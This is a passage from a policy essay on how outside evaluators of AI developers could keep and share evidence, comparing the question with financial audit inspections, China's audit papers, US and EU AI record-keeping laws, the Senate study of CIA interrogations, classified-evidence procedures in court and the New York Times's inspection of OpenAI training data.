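The combined rate for the first four firms fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%, or about 20 of the 256 audits inspectors reviewed in 2025. Smaller firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB found problems in 39% of all the audits it inspected in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

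These rates do not describe all audits, because inspectors tend to choose riskier ones and read only parts of each file. Of the 64 Deloitte audits covered in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other 4. All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk.

A company's accounts can be correct even when inspectors find a deficiency in the audit. In one of the three Deloitte cases, the audit of a consumer goods company, the auditors had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue, and had tested too small a sample of one unit's revenue. The revenue figure might still have been correct. Inspectors often cannot tell, because they have only what the auditor retained and what the company published, with no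 direct access to the company's managers or books. None of the three cases led the client to correct its accounts or Deloitte to change its opinion.

An inspection of working papers mostly shows whether the auditor had good grounds for a finding. An inspector with METR's notes from Anthropic could judge whether the evidence supported its estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. The inspector would need Anthropic's own data to find out whether 80% was right.

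Even with good records, outsiders may not know how far to trust the inspectors. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, questions the sudden fall to 8%. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been about 17%. The post estimates the odds that the one-year drop was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. That calculation assumes the process was otherwise unchanged, but the PCAOB warns that its mix of audits varies from year to year, which makes comparisons unreliable.

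EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post's author suspects that the regulator became more lenient, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft report, and can then appeal to the SEC. The year before, the PCAOB had dated all four large firms' reports the same day. This time the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, which might mean that some firms contested their findings. The author admits that this is speculation. The law keeps the inspection process confidential, so the public can't easily tell whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient.

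Brundage and colleagues propose that, at their higher assurance levels, an oversight body read AI auditors' files in private. The public would face the same difficulty with that body, but it would still be much better than having nobody read the files.

### The Chinese working papers

For about twenty years, American inspectors could not properly check audits of Chinese companies listed in New York because the working papers were in China. *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) reports that most countries reached agreements with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after 2002. China restricted access to audit documents in 2009, citing national security. A pilot inspection programme begun in 2016 soon stalled because the PCAOB judged its access too limited. By 2022 about 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion,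 traded on US exchanges.

This is the closest precedent for AI findings whose evidence remains inaccessible. Investors could read the auditors' conclusions, but no American inspector could read the papers to check whether the auditors had done enough work. Outsiders also couldn't test the reasons for refusing access, because the Chinese government itself decided what counted as a state secret.

Congress broke the deadlock with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row (later shortened to two). In August 2022, with the deadline approaching, the Chinese authorities signed an agreement with the PCAOB.

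The SEC did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, and the two governments described it differently. American officials said inspectors could choose any audit, interview anyone involved and transfer the information they needed to the United States. Inspectors could also see every page unredacted, although some sensitive material would be "view only". In the more restrictive Chinese account, Chinese officials would obtain and hand over all the documents and take part in the interviews, Chinese data law would govern transfers, and the Americans would work from Hong Kong.

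The PCAOB would count its access as complete only if its staff could keep information as needed. They also had to be able to select audits freely, view the full papers, and question everyone involved. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn and read thousands of pages. They asked for two transfers of documents, one halfway through and one at the end, to test whether the Chinese authorities would release copies. The PCAOB (2022) reported that both arrived on time, and in December it declared that it had full access.

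The PCAOB did not disclose how much material its inspectors could only view. An inspector back in Washington could not recheck a detail in that material without asking again. But auditors registered with the PCAOB must keep their working papers for seven years, so the material should still have been in the audit firm's files. View-only access is much less damaging when someone else has a duty to preserve the evidence. AI evaluators on company laptops may have similar access, but no one has shown that anyone has a duty to preserve the evidence they see.

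In the first results, published in 2023, PCAOB inspectors reported serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen, in mainland China, and in three of four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB called those rates unacceptable but said they were in line with first inspections elsewhere. The sample was small, and inspectors had deliberately included types of company that China had previously shielded, such as large state-owned enterprises. The results show that most of these audit opinions rested on too little evidence, though the companies' accounts may still have been accurate. Investors could not have detected the lack of evidence by reading the opinions.

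The PCAOB has further inspection reports on Chinese and Hong Kong auditors dated as recently as December 2025, but American officials still have doubts about the arrangement. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins said the PCAOB's new members would examine suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

### What AI developers must keep

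California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*), became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report on each new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

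This duty covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, which do not include an outside evaluator's report. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, the rule did not require it to explain the redactions publicly or preserve the redacted passages. SB 53 also does not require an outside audit. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the law relies on truthful public summaries and internal company records. California's attorney general can sue over violations, but the law gives the office no specific right to inspect the unredacted text, so it would have to use its general investigative powers.

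New York nearly went much further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The bill also provided for a yearly outside audit. It would have let the attorney general request the unredacted audit report and safety protocol, but gave no equivalent right to the test records.

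The testing duty was still in the bill when legislators passed it in June 2025, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and when the governor signed it that December. The National Law Review described the outside audit as part of the signed law, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that legislators had removed it earlier.

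Neither duty survived. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced most of the act with language close to California's, and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its only explicit retention duty is to keep redacted information for five years. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, normally every three months, but it will not automatically receive the evidence behind them.

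Enforcement of the retention duty also looks weak. The penalty clause lists failures to publish or submit a compliant document, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework, but not failure to keep the unredacted text. A lawyer could perhaps argue that a redacted document does not comply unless the original still exists. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, and might use them to restore something like the lost testing duty.

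The European Union requires more. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, including evaluation results, and to give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

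The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, adds detail for the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories keep records of their evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after a model's release. Their report to the AI Office on each model includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can request more. Five transcripts are far too few to check a rate of 1.5%, but they would let an official see what the company had counted as deception. Because the ten years start at release, it is less clear how long a company must keep records of a checkpoint or an internal model that it never releases.

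| Rule | Who keeps what | For how long | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS 1215 | The auditor keeps working papers | Seven years | PCAOB inspectors |
| ISA 230 | The auditor keeps the audit file | Ordinarily at least five years | Usually the national audit regulator |
| SB 53 | The developer keeps the unredacted text of its published documents | Five years | Nobody has a specific right |
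| RAISE Act, as introduced | The developer keeps its safety protocol, the outside audit report and replicable test records | The model's time in use plus five years | The attorney general, for the protocol and the report |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer keeps the unredacted text of its published documents | Five years | Nobody has a specific right |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer keeps technical documentation and evaluation records | Ten years after release | The AI Office |

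Every AI law in the table makes the developer the main record-keeper, and none requires an outside evaluator to keep working papers. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would at least create a class of evaluators to whom such a rule could apply. It would require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they had followed their own frameworks. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also be assessed by verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Those organisations would submit their reports to the department through a secure channel, so at least one copy would be outside the company.

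The bill also gives verifiers a reason to keep good records for their own protection. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to carry unacceptable risk. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to make. The report alone might prove this, but a verifier accused of missing something would want its notes as well. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include working papers like those the PCAOB requires of auditors.

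### Who should hold the evidence?

The company, the auditor, a regulator or an escrow agent could act as custodian. An escrow agent is a neutral third party that stores material and releases it only under agreed conditions. Software customers already use such agents to hold a supplier's source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt.

| Custodian | Risk of leaks | Risk of tampering | Access later |
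|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Lowest, because nobody makes an extra copy | Highest, because the finding concerns the company | Up to the company, unless a law or contract gives someone a right |
| Auditor | Higher, especially if the auditor's security is weaker than the company's | Moderate, because the auditor may want to hide poor work | Easy for the auditor, and for others if inspectors have a right to it |
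| Regulator | Higher, because one store would hold several companies' secrets | Low, but not immune to political pressure | Good for officials, poor for everyone else |
| Escrow agent | Higher, but the agent can store files it cannot read | Lowest, if neither side controls the agent | Depends entirely on the release terms |

Leaving all the evidence with the company best addresses worries about leaks. But a company with the only copy can change it, lose it or delete it on a routine schedule without anyone noticing. A court can order a company to preserve files for a lawsuit, but that doesn't help if the dispute begins after the files are gone.

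Auditors cannot just replace the company as keepers of the evidence, because they have their own reputations to protect. In 2001 staff at Arthur Andersen shredded documents from their audits of Enron as investigations began, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next year. The law did not end tampering by auditors. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because its staff had altered working papers after obtaining stolen PCAOB information about which audits inspectors would review. Former PCAOB employees had supplied that information, so the regulator had also failed to keep its records secure. A 14-day limit on assembling the audit file leaves less time for such alterations, and a second copy held by someone else would make them easier to detect.

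A regulator can compel access and is likely to outlast any single engagement. But its files may be closed to everyone else, as the argument over the PCAOB's own results shows. New York's amended law similarly exempts the reports and summaries that companies submit from public records requests. The exemption protects trade secrets, but an academic who wanted to dispute a finding would be no better off than before.

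In financial auditing, the client keeps its invoices, the auditor keeps a record of which ones it read and what it concluded from them, and the PCAOB can inspect the auditor's record. An AI company and its evaluator could agree to divide the evidence the same way without waiting for a law. For a fixed period, the company would keep unaltered the transcripts, logs and documents it had shown the evaluator. The evaluator would keep its procedures, its judgements and a list of the files. Checkpoints are more expensive to store, so the agreement might cover only those that a finding depended on.

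An escrow agent would be most useful if a company refused to let even the evaluator's notes leave the building. The evaluator could write its working papers on the company's device, and on the last day both sides could send a sealed, encrypted copy to the agent. The contract would have to specify in advance who could open it, for instance a second evaluator whom both had approved. If the company could veto every request to open it, the copy would be safe from tampering but of little use for checking the finding.

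## What happens when reviewers of secret documents must leave copies and notes behind?

People who review government secrets often have to write their notes in a room they do not control and leave the notes there. Some of their findings have still held up, even though the agency that held the evidence attacked them for years.

To read an American agency's classified documents, an outsider must pass a background check, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and need the information for a particular task. People read the most sensitive material in secure rooms, without phones or cameras. Notes carry the same classification as the material they describe, so the reader cannot take them home. The agency that owns the secrets also reviews anything the reader wants to publish and removes what it considers classified. An AI evaluator who works on a company laptop and submits a report for redaction is in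 much the same position, but without written rules for notes.

### The reading room in Virginia

The best-documented case is the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's study of the CIA's detention programme. Between 2002 and 2009, the agency held at least 119 terrorism suspects in secret prisons. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, which included waterboarding, a form of near-drowning.

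The study began because the CIA had destroyed videotapes of early interrogations in 2005, over the objections of the White House counsel. After the *New York Times* revealed this in 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, assured the committee that written cables were "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes. The committee's chair described these events in a Senate speech in March 2014 (Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*).

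The cables were incomplete. They did not mention that the detainee Abu Zubaydah became "completely unresponsive" in one waterboarding session, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in emails from the CIA's medical and legal staff. The catalogue of tapes also had a 21-hour gap that covered two waterboarding sessions. The CIA had in effect offered a summary in place of the evidence, and the committee could test it only because a second set of records existed.

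In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review. It wanted the documents delivered to its own offices, but Leon Panetta, the CIA's new director, offered access in a CIA-leased building in northern Virginia. According to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014), the committee had threatened to subpoena unredacted documents, and the CIA agreed to show them on certain conditions. Committee staff had to write and store all their notes and drafts on CIA computers in the reading room, which gave the CIA custody of them. An undated set of procedures stated that this material belonged to the committee and was there "solely for the safekeeping and ease of reference".

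The committee had asked for a separate network drive that nobody at the CIA except technicians could open, and the technicians were not to share what they saw. The CIA instead put everything in a common database with permissions on each document, and its technicians could see the whole network. Nobody signed a final agreement. Each time committee staff logged in, they clicked through a standard warning that they had "no expectation of privacy".

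### Missing files

The CIA made more than six million pages available to committee staff over three years. Contractors first read every page to hold back anything irrelevant or privileged. The pages arrived without an index, and the staff asked for a search tool and printed or saved copies of whatever looked important.

In May 2010, Senate Intelligence Committee staff noticed that they could no longer open some of the CIA documents they had been given. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said that CIA personnel first denied removing anything, then blamed contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. By her count, the CIA had removed about 870 documents or pages in February and another 50 in May.

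The accountability board counted 926 documents and gave a more innocent explanation, saying that the CIA had released them by mistake before anyone checked whether they were subject to executive privilege, the president's right to withhold internal advice. The agency later restored most of them and apologised, and the White House agreed that the CIA should not remove documents this way again.

Even if the removal began as a clerical error, it exposed a weakness in the arrangement. Without an index, staff could notice that a file was gone only if they remembered it, so documents that nobody had opened yet could have been removed undetected. A numbered list would have helped, and a cryptographic commitment to the whole set could have revealed any missing file.

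The committee did know about another gap. The White House withheld about 9,400 further documents while it considered claiming privilege, and never answered the committee's repeated requests for them. The committee published the number, so readers at least know the size of this gap.

### The Panetta Review

While the CIA was handing over documents, some of its staff wrote summaries of them for Panetta. Drafts of these summaries, known as the Panetta Review, ended up on the committee's side of the network. Feinstein said her staff found the drafts with the CIA's search tool in 2010, and that most of them later disappeared. The drafts became important in June 2013, when the CIA formally disputed parts of the committee's study. Feinstein said the agency was denying things its own review had acknowledged.

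Her staff then took a printed portion to a safe in the Senate. Under letters exchanged in 2009, CIA reviewers were supposed to check a document before it left the building. The staff did this check themselves, removing the names of junior CIA personnel and the locations of prisons. Feinstein argued that this followed the spirit of the agreement, and that the destroyed tapes and missing files justified the precaution. Her reasons were good, but by her own account the staff bypassed the agreed procedure.

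The CIA considered the drafts privileged and outside the scope of the study, because its staff had written them after a cut-off date of January 2009. Feinstein replied that the committee's requests had no such limit. Some CIA officers also suspected that her staff had exploited a fault in the search tool, which would have been a security breach that the agency had a duty to investigate.

In January 2014, CIA personnel searched the committee's side of the network. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) names no one but concludes that two lawyers and three technicians gained or arranged improper access to the committee's drives. CIA security staff also ran a keyword search of the committee staff's emails and read some of them, unaware that the director, John Brennan, had ordered a halt. The agency had also reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for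 possible crimes, but the inspector general found that the referral was based on inaccurate information. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side, and Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders.

Brennan also convened the accountability board, which disagreed with most of the inspector general's conclusions. In *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), the CIA Office of Inspector General had inferred from the 2009 letters a "common understanding" that the drives were off limits. The board thought the letters settled much less. It pointed to the login warning and to earlier searches, some of which committee staff had requested. It accepted that security staff had improperly seen five emails, but described them as trivial and recommended no discipline.

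The CIA was judging its own employees, so the board's leniency deserves some scepticism. But the board was right that nobody had agreed what to do about a suspected breach. It recommended that future shared networks have signed terms on ownership, monitoring and incident reporting. An AI evaluator whose notes sit on a company's laptop needs the same terms, including a rule on when the company may read the notes.

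The board also rejected a finding because the investigators had kept poor records. The inspector general had concluded that the three technicians were not forthcoming in their first interviews. When the board asked for evidence, it learned that there was no recording or transcript and that the notes did not give the exact questions. One investigator could not remember what he or she had shown a technician in a later interview. The technicians may well have been evasive, but nobody could demonstrate it months later.

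### 38,000 footnotes

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved its study in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6. The full version has more than 6,700 pages and about 38,000 footnotes, and it remains classified. In 2014 the committee released a redacted summary of about 500 pages, *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). Two of its 20 findings were that the enhanced interrogation techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the interrogations were far more brutal than the CIA had told policymakers.

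Many footnotes identify a cable by the office that sent it and the time it was sent. For example, "ALEC (182321Z JUL 02)" refers to a cable sent at 23:21 Greenwich Mean Time on 18 July 2002. The reference doesn't disclose the cable's contents, but anyone with access to the CIA's files can find the cable and check whether the committee described it fairly. Invoice numbers in a financial auditor's working papers similarly let a reviewer find the original invoices.

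Such a citation is useful only while somebody keeps the document. In May 2009 Panetta ordered CIA personnel to preserve their records of the programme. Without that order, many of the footnotes might now cite documents that no longer exist. The agency had already deleted some emails under its ordinary rules, so in a few cases the committee had to cite a longer email chain that contained the missing message.

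The footnotes also helped the committee's opponents. The CIA's June 2013 response alleged errors of fact and interpretation. It also argued that misleading the government on the scale the committee described would have taken "a years-long conspiracy among CIA leaders at all levels", a passage quoted by Good Morning America. Six Republican senators went back to the CIA's records and reached very different conclusions (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, *Minority Views*, 2014). The CIA then published 13 corrections to its own response in its *Note to the Reader* (2014).

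| Question | The committee's position | The challenge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the CIA's inspector general establish that interrogators used additional unauthorised techniques on one detainee? | Yes | Chambliss and colleagues: the inspector general had only heard allegations, which were disputed or ambiguous | The committee changed its wording to "allegations" |
| How many people did the CIA hold? | At least 119 | CIA: an unfinished internal count went "as high as 112" | The CIA corrected this to "at least 112" |
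| Did interrogating Khalid Shaykh Mohammad, the planner of the 9/11 attacks, help to capture the terrorist leader Hambali? | No, not through the enhanced techniques | CIA: his information was a crucial link | The CIA admitted that another detainee had given key information earlier, but stood by its conclusion |
| Did Abu Zubaydah identify the al-Qaeda recruit Jose Padilla before the enhanced techniques began? | Yes, in April 2002, months before the Justice Department approved them | Chambliss and colleagues: he had by then gone without sleep for 126.5 of 136 hours | Unresolved |

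On Padilla, the two sides largely agreed about the dates but disagreed about whether sleep deprivation in April counted as an enhanced technique, which could not be settled from any cable.

Chambliss and his colleagues in the minority had a stronger complaint, that the committee interviewed no CIA officials for the study. The Justice Department was investigating some of them, and the agency would not compel its staff to appear, so the committee relied on older interviews by the CIA's inspector general and historians. The minority replied that the committee could have called witnesses after the criminal investigation ended in August 2012. A cited document can show what an officer wrote, but the officer might have had a good explanation that nobody wrote down.

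The CIA did not publicise its corrections, and the Senate committee reportedly learned of them only in February 2016, more than a year after their release (Poplin (2016), in *What's in the CIA's Note to the Reader*). By then the corrections had a limited effect on the argument. Brennan (2014), in *Statement from Director Brennan on the SSCI Study*, had already acknowledged that the programme had shortcomings and the agency made mistakes, though the CIA continued to defend the value of the intelligence.

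### Why the findings survived

Besides the footnotes and the preservation order, the committee had a second set of records to compare with the official account. Emails filled gaps in the cables, and the inspector general's old interviews partly replaced the ones the committee could not conduct. Feinstein could check the CIA's denials against the printed pages in the Senate safe. All of this evidence came from the CIA, but different people had created it for different purposes, which made a consistent false account harder to maintain.

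The committee could also protest effectively, whereas staff without such a sponsor might have given up. Feinstein raised the missing files with the White House counsel. She later described the search of her staff's computers on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects senators from being sued or prosecuted for what they say. She regarded the criminal referral as a possible attempt to intimidate her staff. Three weeks after the speech, the committee voted 11 to 3 to seek publication.

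Publication still took eight months of argument over redactions. The executive branch removed even the pseudonyms of CIA officers, so readers of the public version often cannot tell whether the same person appears in two episodes. The committee also replaced some exact dates with vaguer periods at the CIA's request. Only people cleared to read the full study can still trace these officers and dates.

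Copies of the full study went to the White House, the CIA and four other departments or offices, which helped preserve the study. In 2015 the committee's new chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies, and agencies began doing so in 2017. By then the CIA inspector general's office had accidentally destroyed its copy. President Obama had placed one in his presidential papers, where a later chairman could not take it back.

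### Summaries in criminal trials

Criminal courts face a related problem when the government prosecutes somebody using secret evidence. A defendant could pressure prosecutors into dropping the charges by threatening to reveal secrets in court. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to deal with this tactic, known as graymail.

The act lets a judge approve a substitute for a secret document. Before trial, prosecutors can ask permission to delete parts of a document, summarise it, or admit the facts it would tend to prove. They can make this request to the judge without the defence present. If the defence already knows the secret and wants to use it at trial, the judge holds a closed hearing. The judge may then allow a summary only if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability" to make a defence.

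If the government still refuses to disclose something the defence needs, the judge can strike a witness's testimony, decide a disputed fact against the government, or dismiss the charges. The party that keeps the secret therefore bears the consequences. An AI company that redacts an auditor's best evidence usually faces no comparable penalty, and readers are left less sure of the finding.

The court also keeps the withheld material under seal, so that an appeal court can compare the original with the substitute. This happened in the case of Pete Seda, who ran the American branch of an Islamic charity in Oregon and was convicted of tax fraud. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because the judges had read the classified original and decided that the summary was slanted and left out facts that helped him, which nobody could have discovered from the summary alone.

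Defence lawyers object that the judge often has to decide what would help the defence without hearing from the people who know its case best. Lawyers can submit a private outline of their case, but they have to guess what the secret document contains. Even when a lawyer has a clearance and can read the document, the client usually cannot, and the client may be the only person who could spot a wrong date or name. Prosecutors answer that some trials could not happen without substitutes for the secret documents. That is probably true, but it does not help the defence detect a bad summary.

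### Lawyers' notes at Guantánamo

In 2004, the Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts through habeas corpus petitions. Their lawyers then needed to read classified evidence and meet their clients. A federal judge issued a protective order in November 2004, and another judge adopted similar rules in 2008.

Under these orders, lawyers needed security clearances and had to treat whatever a prisoner told them as classified until someone had reviewed it. The government sent their interview notes in sealed packages to a secure facility near Washington, where the lawyers read evidence and drafted classified filings. If they wanted to take notes out, a privilege team checked the notes for secrets. The team's members could not work on the government's side of the case and generally could not reveal the notes to those who did.

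A court security officer, who answered to the court, controlled the lawyers' classified papers until the case and all appeals were over, and then had to destroy them. These rules protected the notes from the opposing side and preserved them for an appeal. They were much less help to anyone who wanted to check the case ten years later, although the court kept its own sealed copies of the filings.

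The lawyers complained mainly about having to travel to Virginia from all over the country to consult their own notes, and about being unable to show a prisoner the classified allegations against him. The prisoner might therefore never learn which informant had accused him or have a chance to explain why the informant was lying.

In 2012 the government tried to replace the court's rules for prisoners who had no active case. Its new terms would have required lawyers to get the government's permission to see classified papers again, including ones they had written themselves. Chief Judge Royce Lamberth rejected the change and kept the court's order in force, but the lawyers' access to their own work had depended on his willingness to defend it. An AI evaluator who leaves notes on a company's device could lose access to them as soon as the contract ends, and probably could not ask a judge to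 restore it.

### What AI evaluators cannot compel

The Senate committee could threaten a subpoena, which is partly why the CIA let it read unredacted documents. A judge can order disclosure and punish a refusal, and parties to ordinary civil lawsuits can ask a court to make each other produce evidence. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce work inside AI companies by agreement. If a company removes a file or turns down a request, they can complain to its executives (or, in Transluce's case, to a board committee), report the restriction or leave.

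Protest is also riskier for them. The CIA could not remove Feinstein from the Senate, whereas METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. The committee's power was still limited. It never obtained the 9,400 documents, and the CIA refused to give it the final Panetta Review.

An evaluator without legal powers could get some of the Senate study's protections through a contract. The company could promise to preserve the files it shows the evaluator, number them, and let the evaluator publish the numbers, which would reveal almost nothing about the contents. It could also agree not to open the evaluator's notes without telling the evaluator. If the company broke these promises, the evaluator might be able to sue, but could not order it to produce the files as a committee or a judge could.

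## How do courts let parties test evidence they may inspect but not copy?

In American civil cases, each side must show the other its relevant evidence before trial, during a stage called discovery. A software company accused of infringing a patent usually has to let the other side's experts read its source code, which is among its most valuable secrets, but they can copy very little of it. The experts' conclusions must still stand up to cross-examination, so courts have developed rules for testing a conclusion when one side controls the evidence.

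### A source-code inspection

Many lawyers start from the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a template from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley. The two sides adapt it and a judge signs it, so anyone who breaks its terms risks punishment for contempt.

Suppose a small firm accuses a large one of copying its method for compressing video. The small firm must first name its expert and disclose who employs the expert, who has paid for the expert's work in the past five years, and which cases the expert has testified in. Past and current employees of either company or its competitors do not qualify. The large firm then has 14 days to object in detail. If they cannot agree, a judge decides, and the large firm must prove that the risk of disclosure outweighs the need for it. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce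 staff who will work on its pilot, but neither organisation has published any grounds or deadline for an objection.

The expert reads the code during business hours in a secure room, normally at the office of the large firm's lawyers. The computer in the room has no connection to the internet or other machines. The expert can search the code but cannot copy any of it onto another device. The large firm may watch, but only to make sure nobody records or transmits the code.

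The expert can ask for printouts of limited portions of the code needed for a court filing, an expert report, a trial or a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. The expert may not print code just to read it more comfortably. The large firm numbers every page so both sides can cite the same passage later. If the large firm objects to the amount, the small firm must justify the request. The small firm keeps the paper in a locked area and may not scan it.

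The small firm must also record everyone who inspects the code and, according to the template, some cases may also call for the dates and times of visits. This record helps trace a leak, but a second expert could not use it to repeat the inspection, because it does not list the files the first expert opened.

The template has no specific rule on taking notes in the room, so the two sides have to negotiate one. In a 2013 case summarised in Ediscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the court approved a protocol that required reviewers to take notes on an encrypted computer supplied by Apple. The protocol also banned mobile phones, and Apple promised a landline instead. Anyone with the encryption key could read the notes, so a protocol like this should specify who holds it.

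Within 60 days of the end of the case and any appeals, the small firm must return or destroy the protected material, including copies, summaries and extracts, and certify in writing that it has done so. But its lawyers may keep an archive of court filings, transcripts, exhibits, correspondence and expert reports, along with the notes and analyses they and their experts prepared for the case. They may keep these even if they contain protected material, but they must still keep that material confidential.

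Ten years later, the lawyers could therefore still explain what their expert concluded and why. They would have the printed pages that became exhibits, but to check anything else they would need the large firm's own copy of the code. Financial auditors are in a similar position when they keep their working papers and the client keeps the invoices. The template sets no date for destroying the archive and does not require the large firm to preserve the code after the case.

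### Testing an expert's conclusion

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a hired expert who will testify to give the other side a written report. The report must contain the expert's opinions, the reasons for them, and the facts or data the expert considered, including evidence the expert rejected. An expert who drew one sample of transcripts, disliked the result and drew another would have to disclose both samples. The other side can then question the expert under oath, and the judge can exclude an opinion if the expert left out something important. But the rule generally protects drafts of the report, and much of what the expert and the lawyers say to each other, from disclosure.

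Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party present a summary or calculation of records too bulky to examine in court. The party must make the originals or duplicates available to the other parties "for examination or copying, or both", and the judge can order the party to bring them to court. A party could use this rule to tell a jury that 6 of 400 transcripts were deceptive without reading all 400 aloud, provided the other side had a chance to study them.

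The phrase "or both" means that inspection without copying can be enough. A judge can also keep the originals from the public by restricting them to the opposing lawyers and experts, who can challenge the summary on behalf of a client who never sees the evidence. No outside expert has a comparable opportunity to challenge METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

When the two sides' experts disagree, Rule 706 allows the judge to appoint a neutral one. The judge can ask the parties for nominations and, in civil cases, decides how they split the fee. The expert reports any findings to both sides, and either side can depose the expert, call them as a witness and cross-examine them. For example, in Oracle's copyright and patent suit against Google, Judge William Alsup appointed the economist James Kearl to independently estimate the damages.

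Judges seldom appoint a neutral expert, partly because they expect the parties to supply the expertise and partly because a jury may defer too readily to the court's choice. A neutral expert would be most useful in a dispute over judgement. For example, if the two sides' experts disagreed about which of the 400 transcripts were deceptive, a neutral expert could relabel them without knowing either side's labels.

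These procedures work only if the evidence still exists. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act when electronic information that a party should have preserved is lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. If the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it.

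The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit. An AI company that routinely deletes transcripts a month after an audit would not normally breach this duty if nobody had threatened to sue, although it might breach a contract or another law.

### The New York Times in OpenAI's sandbox

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products without permission, and other publishers brought similar cases. In April 2025, a dozen lawsuits moved to the Manhattan court of Judge Sidney Stein, where Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The newspapers and magazines, which file together as the News Plaintiffs, wanted to know which of their articles were in OpenAI's training data and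 how often ChatGPT reproduced them. An AI auditor might well ask the same questions.

At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools that could search the training data efficiently. It proposed letting the publishers search the data themselves on laptops it would provide in a single room in San Francisco. The judge called this a "sandbox", and the two sides agreed on an inspection protocol on 4 October, according to the News Plaintiffs (2024). The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they needed and had shut down searches in progress.

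On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, according to Sensi's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the original folder structure, so the publishers could not rely on the recovered data to show where their articles had been used. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the publishers' lawyers wrote that they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional.

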